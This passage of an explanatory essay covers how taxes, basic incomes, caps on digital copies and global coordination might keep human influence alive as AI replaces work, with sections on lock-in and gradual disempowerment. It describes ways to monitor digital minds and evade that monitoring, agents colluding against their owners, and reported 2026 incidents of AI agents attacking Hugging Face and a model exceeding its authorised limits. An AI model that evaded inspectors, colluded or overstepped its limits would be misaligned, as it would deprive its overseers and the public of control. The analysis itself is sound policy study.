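Shared ownership is less exposed than taxes to companies moving abroad, because a public fund can hold shares in foreign companies. Companies might still move to avoid handing over their shares. Garman proposes basing each company's contribution on its sales within the country. This works as long as the country's residents and businesses have money to spend, but it fails for a company that sells mostly to other AI companies abroad.

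Countries with little AI capital face a worse problem because most of the profits arise abroad. Korinek and Stiglitz note that when new trade makes some countries poorer, only cross-border transfers can make up the loss. The $12,000 payment looks affordable for the world as a whole, but it would require rich countries to pay residents of poor ones far more than they do now.

Competition between states also weakens limits on copying. Hanson argued in 1994 that without a world government or strong international agreements, banning emulations would only delay them, since some country would develop them anyway. He also thought delay would make the change more sudden and more unequal, because computers would be cheaper by then and the first emulations could quickly fill almost every kind of job before others could compete.

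Even a worldwide rule would face evasion. A tax on copies or a minimum wage for them would give owners a reason to hide them, and Hanson expected that people might use cryptography to conceal copying. An equal payment to every digital mind would give owners a reason to report minds that don't exist.

Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to monitor privately owned computers able to run digital minds. They suggest that a digital inspector could examine everything on a machine, report only whether a crime was taking place and then discard its memories. Everyone could read the inspector's source code. This might protect privacy better than a human search, but only if the owner couldn't deceive the inspector and the government couldn't secretly alter it.

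Modest evasion would do little harm to a tax. If owners hid 5% of copies, the government would lose about 5% of the revenue. Evasion is more serious for a cap on the number of copies, because hidden copies can make further copies. If they began as 1% of the total and doubled every year while the legal population stayed constant, they would be the majority in seven years. By then they would need a lot of hardware and electricity, so inspecting chip factories and power supplies could be more effective than searching for software.

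### What governments and companies have proposed

Some AI companies say they expect to pay more tax. According to Jackson and Kanik, OpenAI called in 2026 for governments to rely more on taxing capital. It mentioned higher taxes on the largest capital gains and on corporate income, and possibly measures aimed at lasting profits from AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that the answer would involve "taxes on people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies."

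These statements are useful because they make it harder for the companies to oppose such taxes later. But the companies give up little by making them while the taxes don't exist. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that each innovator contributes only slightly to inequality and so has little reason to act alone. Innovators often lobby for tax exemptions, even though they might be better off as a group if they shared enough to prevent a political backlash.

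Governments have tested universal basic incomes (UBIs), but Growiec and colleagues reported in September 2026 that no country had permanently introduced one. Trials have generally found that people feel better and more secure and work about as much as before, which counters the common objection that a UBI would discourage work. But a trial with a small group doesn't test whether a country can keep paying everyone after most wages have disappeared.

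## Would the outcome be permanent?

A government might adopt these policies only after people had lost most of their income or property. Whether the policies would still work depends on why the human share had stayed low. Those with the power to raise it may not have wanted to. For example, if a country's voters could tax data centres but preferred not to, one election could change that. It is also possible that nobody could raise the share any more, because voters had chosen the tax but the police took orders from the data centres' owners.

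Lock-in is a state that lasts because nobody inside it is able to reverse it, or because nobody is willing to. A lack of will is usually easier to overcome than a lack of power, since people change their minds and younger people replace older ones. But a lack of will could last just as long if agents whose aims never changed made the decisions.

### From low wages to extinction

Low wages are the easiest change to reverse. A transfer offsets them as soon as people receive it, even if wages never recover.

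Sold assets are harder to get back. Suppose a family sells a field for $100,000, and land prices then rise by 10% a year. Thirty years later, the field costs $1.7 million. If the family invested the money at 20% a year, it has about $24 million and can easily buy the field back, but if it spent the money, it can't. People as a whole could also change the law. Governments already force owners to sell land for roads and railways, so as long as people controlled the legislature and the courts, they could recover what they had sold.

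Recovery is much harder if vast numbers of copies have their own legal claims. A commenter on *Superintelligence 17* listed three common beliefs: everyone should be able to vote, almost everyone should be able to reproduce, and nobody should be able to buy an election. Upholding all three would be hard if minds could copy themselves cheaply. If a digital mind costs $100 a year to run, as in the earlier example, somebody could create as many voters as there are people for $820 billion a year, about 0.7% of world output. People would then need the copies' consent to change the rules. Taking away the copies' votes by force could start a war, and would wrong them if they had moral status.

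Another commenter expected humans to avoid the problem by refusing to treat digital minds as persons, which would be convenient for humans whether or not it was justified.

Losing control of the courts and armed forces would be worse still, because people could no longer enforce any of the other remedies. They would depend on the goodwill of whoever commanded the police and the army, or on a rival power taking their side. Human extinction is the only change on this list certain to be permanent.

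### How people could lose their leverage

People could lose control of the state without anyone taking it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways people influence the state, the economy and culture. They do so explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy, and implicitly because all three have always needed human work.

A government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its people educated and productive. It also needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on their neighbours, and judges and officials, who use discretion in applying the law. Even totalitarian governments have needed people to staff their security services. AI could do all of these jobs. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI might predict and suppress unrest before it put pressure on the government, and that laws written by AI could become too complex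 for people to follow without AI.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument about companies and governments in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of some states rich in oil or minerals to neglect their citizens because their revenue comes from those resources. Drago and Laine expect AI to give powerful people the same reason to stop investing in everyone else. They warn that today's power structures could become permanent, leaving no way for anyone to rise.

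Time's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* calls work most people's main bargaining chip. Workers won higher pay and the 40-hour week because the economy depended on them. A strike by a fifth of all workers cuts a government's revenue by 10% if taxes on wages provide half of that revenue, but by only 0.2% if they provide 1% of it.

Redistribution can make this worse. A person living on a universal basic income needs government money to buy food, while the government no longer needs that person's taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that using the state to fix the economy shifts the problem to the state, which gains economic leverage over its citizens. Universal basic capital would give the government less leverage, but only while people controlled the courts that protected their shares.

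### Why nobody stops alone

Many governments and companies might foresee this outcome and still continue. A company that has people check every decision may lose customers to one that lets its agents decide. Kulveit and colleagues think countries face the same pressure. If only some countries limit AI to protect human influence, people may end up with the least influence in the most powerful economies. Kulveit and colleagues regard most such limits as stopgaps, because the more a limit costs companies, the more they gain by evading it.

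Restraint becomes dangerous sooner when economies grow faster. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) considers economies that double every few weeks. If two countries' economies start out equal, and one doubles every three weeks while the other has stricter rules and doubles every four, the faster one is twenty times larger after a year. At today's growth rates, an economy growing by 3% a year would take about 300 years to become twenty times larger than one growing by 2%. Countries can therefore exercise restraint now that might be too dangerous later.

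A smaller economy can still be secure, since many small countries live safely beside much larger neighbours, and nuclear weapons can deter even a much stronger attacker. Shulman argues that deterrence could fail against emulations that accept deletion as part of ordinary life. He imagines a war in which retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's population. That would be a catastrophe for people, but a group of copies could restore its dead from saved files as it built new hardware with the spoils. The group would still lose its old hardware, so the spoils would have to be worth more than the data centres and power stations the war destroyed.

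The argument also assumes uninterrupted progress in AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies this as an assumption they share. A war, a chip shortage or a political backlash could interrupt progress. That would give people time but wouldn't remove the competition, which would resume when progress did.

### What resource-rich states suggest

Some states, known as rentier states, already depend largely on income that doesn't come from their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and that rulers can use resource money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Equatorial Guinea has had the same president since 1979, and many of its people are still poor after decades of oil income.

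By contrast, South Korea and Taiwan had little oil, and their autocratic governments needed educated workers. Kulveit and colleagues credit investment in education and the rule of law with much of those countries' move to democracy about two generations later.

Norway, the obvious counterexample, was a well-established democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it puts the government's oil revenue into a public investment fund. Qatar is harder for both sides to explain. Its citizens have little say in government, but they receive free schooling and healthcare and often well-paid government jobs. Most residents are foreign workers, who get far less.

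These cases suggest that a state can treat people well without needing their work, and that how it treats them depends on whether it counts them as members and how strong its institutions were when the money arrived. Democracies also pay pensions to people who will never work again, though pensioners vote, paid taxes for decades, and have children who are still working.

None of these states is a clean test, because they all still need people. Norway taxes wages as well as oil. Qatar needs foreigners to build its roads and human soldiers to guard its rulers. If AI did all this work, a state could neglect its people more thoroughly than any oil state has, and they would have fewer ways to resist.

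### Voters, owners and loyal agents

People begin with nearly every legal advantage. They hold all the votes and own the AI companies, and human legislatures write the laws on what agents may own. People would be disempowered only if they gave up these advantages or failed to use them.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave the English aristocracy as an example of owners who lost out despite starting from a strong position. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth that industry created. Many of them stayed rich, but their share of the total fell. They also shared power with manufacturers and workers whom the country could not do without. In an automated economy, the country would instead depend on the AI agents or whoever controlled them.

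People might also use AI to defend themselves. If agents reliably do what their owners want, a voter could ask one to read a 3,000-page bill, find the clause that threatens her income and organise opposition to it. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates of this kind. They could restore some of the influence that people would otherwise lose as laws and markets became too complex or too fast for them.

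A loyal agent can't solve every problem it identifies, though. It may warn a company's owner that replacing the last human managers will contribute to a world in which people have no influence, but still have to recommend replacing them if the owner's rivals are replacing theirs. Universal access to AI advice also wouldn't give everyone equal influence, because people with more money could afford more and better agents.

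In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Guive Assadi argues that AIs that own property would come to rely on the property system, and so would not kill people or steal from them. If he is right, letting agents own property makes human property safer, but it also makes a low human share harder to reverse, because a government that tried to take back the agents' land would undermine the same system that protects people's houses.

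### Could a single authority form later?

If competition keeps people from acting, one remedy is to end the competition. In a 2004 essay on human evolution, Bostrom argued that global coordination would be the only way to stop harmful selection if the agents that compete best do nothing valuable and no country can protect the valuable ones on its own.

The earlier example of two types of agent shows why the remedy has to be global. A worldwide tax of 5% on the income of type B, which spends nothing on people, would slow its growth from 20% a period to 19%, the same as type A's. Selection would then stop, and the revenue could go to people. If a country with half the world's capital imposed the tax alone, and all capital elsewhere grew by 20% a period, the country's share would fall from half to a tenth in about 260 periods.

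The body that imposed such a tax would be a singleton, though Bostrom stresses that it needn't have the rigidity or micromanagement people associate with large bureaucracies. At the end of chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, he asks whether a singleton could form even if the world was multipolar just after advanced AI arrived. The possible routes he considers are a second technological leap that gives one group a decisive lead, groups of copies that act as one, and a treaty.

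Population growth could make a second leap less likely. As one reader of *Superintelligence 17* pointed out, if everyone lived near subsistence, perhaps nobody would have enough spare capital to pay for difficult AI research. But a group of copies with a common aim could pool its savings, even if each member had very little.

Shulman describes how copies might coordinate as a superorganism, a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. The group saves the state of one member when its loyalties are known, then tests copies of that member in staged situations and inspects their software. It runs as many copies as it needs and replaces each one after a short time, before the copy's values can drift. An army, a civil service and a police force could all consist of copies of the same trusted individual.

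Two groups that distrusted each other could use the same method to enforce a treaty. Teams with members from both sides would inspect each country. Every inspector could raise the alarm independently, but only through short, public messages that could not hide a code. The inspectors would also regularly return to an earlier saved state, which would erase any secrets they had learned. Each country could therefore admit foreign inspectors without helping a future attacker. Shulman suggests that extending the arrangement to more groups could produce a singleton.

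He thinks there could be one such copy for each of the other residents. The cost of such close supervision depends on the cost of running each copy. At $2 an hour, an inspector working around the clock for each of the world's 8.2 billion people would cost $144 trillion a year in total, more than the world now produces. At $100 a year each, the inspectors would cost $820 billion a year.

Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, treated Shulman's paper as support for the view that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. Even if such a mind were made up of a billion identical copies with the same aims, the copies would still have to pass information around and decide who does what. They would also have the same blind spots, including any flaw in the original that testing missed.

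AI agents may be able to make agreements that people can't. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, discuss agents that can read each other's source code. Suppose two companies can each either hold back or race, with these payoffs (the first company's payoff comes first):

| | Second holds back | Second races |
|---|---|---|
| First holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

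Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1. Suppose instead that each company hands the decision to a program that can read the other's program. Both use the instruction "hold back if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise race." Both hold back and get 3. If either company switches to a program that races, the other program races too, and the company that switched gets only 1. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described this solution in 2004.

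This technique works only if each side can check that the program it reads is the one running. Agents could also use it to fix prices or collude against their owners. Hadfield and Koh warn that developers can't be sure what goals their agents are pursuing, which makes it risky to let those agents commit people to anything permanent.

### Attempts to coordinate in 2026

The AI industry's attempts to slow down are a small test of whether competitors can restrain themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Kulveit and colleagues predict similar behaviour.

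But companies did sometimes stop alone. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). These decisions are better evidence that a company will sometimes stop alone than that it would stop for the sake of people in general, because a model that breaks into other companies' computers is also a danger to the company that built it.

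In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry agreement on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Admitting evaluators burdens a company much less than slowing down. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

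Two recent agreements involving the US government do not limit how quickly anyone can develop AI. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes as voluntary. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China a few days earlier.

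These efforts are too recent for anyone to know whether they will lead to binding limits. The conditions also differed from those in the Malthusian argument. A handful of companies led by people can meet in one room, which millions of competing agents can't do, but the companies had none of the inspectors or readable programs that might let competitors trust one another.

### Institutions that could last for millions of years

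Past empires and constitutions have all eventually changed or collapsed, because rulers died, officials reinterpreted their orders, or neighbours invaded. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI could remove most of these causes. They think it would become technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals almost perfectly, and to build institutions that competently pursued them for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

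Digital storage makes preservation possible. Suppose each bit in a file has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year, and an institution keeps several copies and once a year corrects each bit to match the majority. With three copies of a file of ten trillion bits, about 30 errors would remain after each year's correction. With nine copies, an error would remain about once every 800 trillion years, on average.

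This calculation assumes that errors occur independently in each copy, but a war or a faulty update could damage all nine at once. Even a perfectly preserved text can acquire a new meaning, as has happened with old constitutions. An institution could guard against this by also preserving AI systems that understand what the founders meant. Whenever a new question arose, it could run an unaltered version and compare its answer with those of the systems in charge.

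The institution would also need to be strong enough that no rival could overthrow it. The argument therefore applies best to a singleton, or to a group of powers that have agreed to defend the same rules. Under fierce competition, an institution that never changed might lose to one that adapted.

*AGI and Lock-in* covers what is feasible in much more depth than what is likely. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, the writer Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest points in his argument that this could be the most important century in history. He calls his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says it had no in-depth technical report behind it, only some informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies some of the missing detail, but the argument is untested because nobody has built an institution of this kind.

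The same methods could entrench almost any distribution. Shulman writes that the uniform police force he describes could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or permanent totalitarianism. It could guarantee people a tenth of all resources forever, or ensure that they get nothing.

Even well-meant rules could turn out badly if nobody could change them. A permanent right to $12,000 a year would give people only 0.08% of income after thousandfold growth. A permanent right to an equal income for every mind would reward whoever made the most copies. A guaranteed share of income, such as 10%, avoids both problems as long as the rule also prevents copying from diluting the part that goes to people.

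Drago and Laine are wary of handing so much power to any central authority. In Time, they object to safety plans that involve tracking every AI chip and licensing the training of models, because deciding who controls AI also decides who has power. They would rather protect society with more secure software and better pandemic defences, and let ordinary people own and run AI themselves. This would make it harder for any one group to entrench itself. It would also leave nobody able to stop a race between the owners, so people who fear Malthusian competition have reason to want the central control that people who fear tyranny have reason to oppose.

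### How late could people act?

Gradual change makes it easy to wait too long. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative" disempowerment in which people keep getting richer while their influence shrinks. Crime might be falling and public services improving when action would be easiest. In the "absolute" form, people struggle to meet basic needs. The damage would be obvious by then, but they might have little power left to repair it.

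Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. These would be better early warnings than wages, which can keep rising until shortly before they collapse.

Each remedy has a different deadline. Transfers can come late, as long as people still control the legislature. Rules about digital citizens have to be in place before there are many of them. If a million digital minds could vote and their number doubled every month, they would outnumber people in about thirteen months, and many legislatures take longer than that to pass a major law. Limits on automated police and armies have to come while people can still refuse to serve.

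Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. He thought most of that risk came from a handover of control between 2030 and 2040. The estimate is one person's judgement, and it covers pollution and war as well as competition for resources.

Acting early is also risky, since people might entrench a rule before they understand the situation. Starting with measures that are easy to undo reduces this risk. A government can lift a cap on copying in a day if it proves unnecessary, but if there was no cap and a trillion minds now exist, it can't reduce their number without deleting them or persuading them to stop running. The same reasoning favours temporary bans on selling land to AI agents, and laws that expire unless a legislature renews them.

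Expansion into space could set the last deadline for forming a single authority. Shulman thinks emulations would have to form a singleton before they dispersed, because doing so later would be infeasible. The nearest star beyond the Sun is a little over four light years away, so a government on Earth would wait more than eight years for a reply from a colony there. If the colony's economy doubled every year, it would grow about 300-fold in that time. The government could still control what the colonists did if it had fixed their aims before they left.
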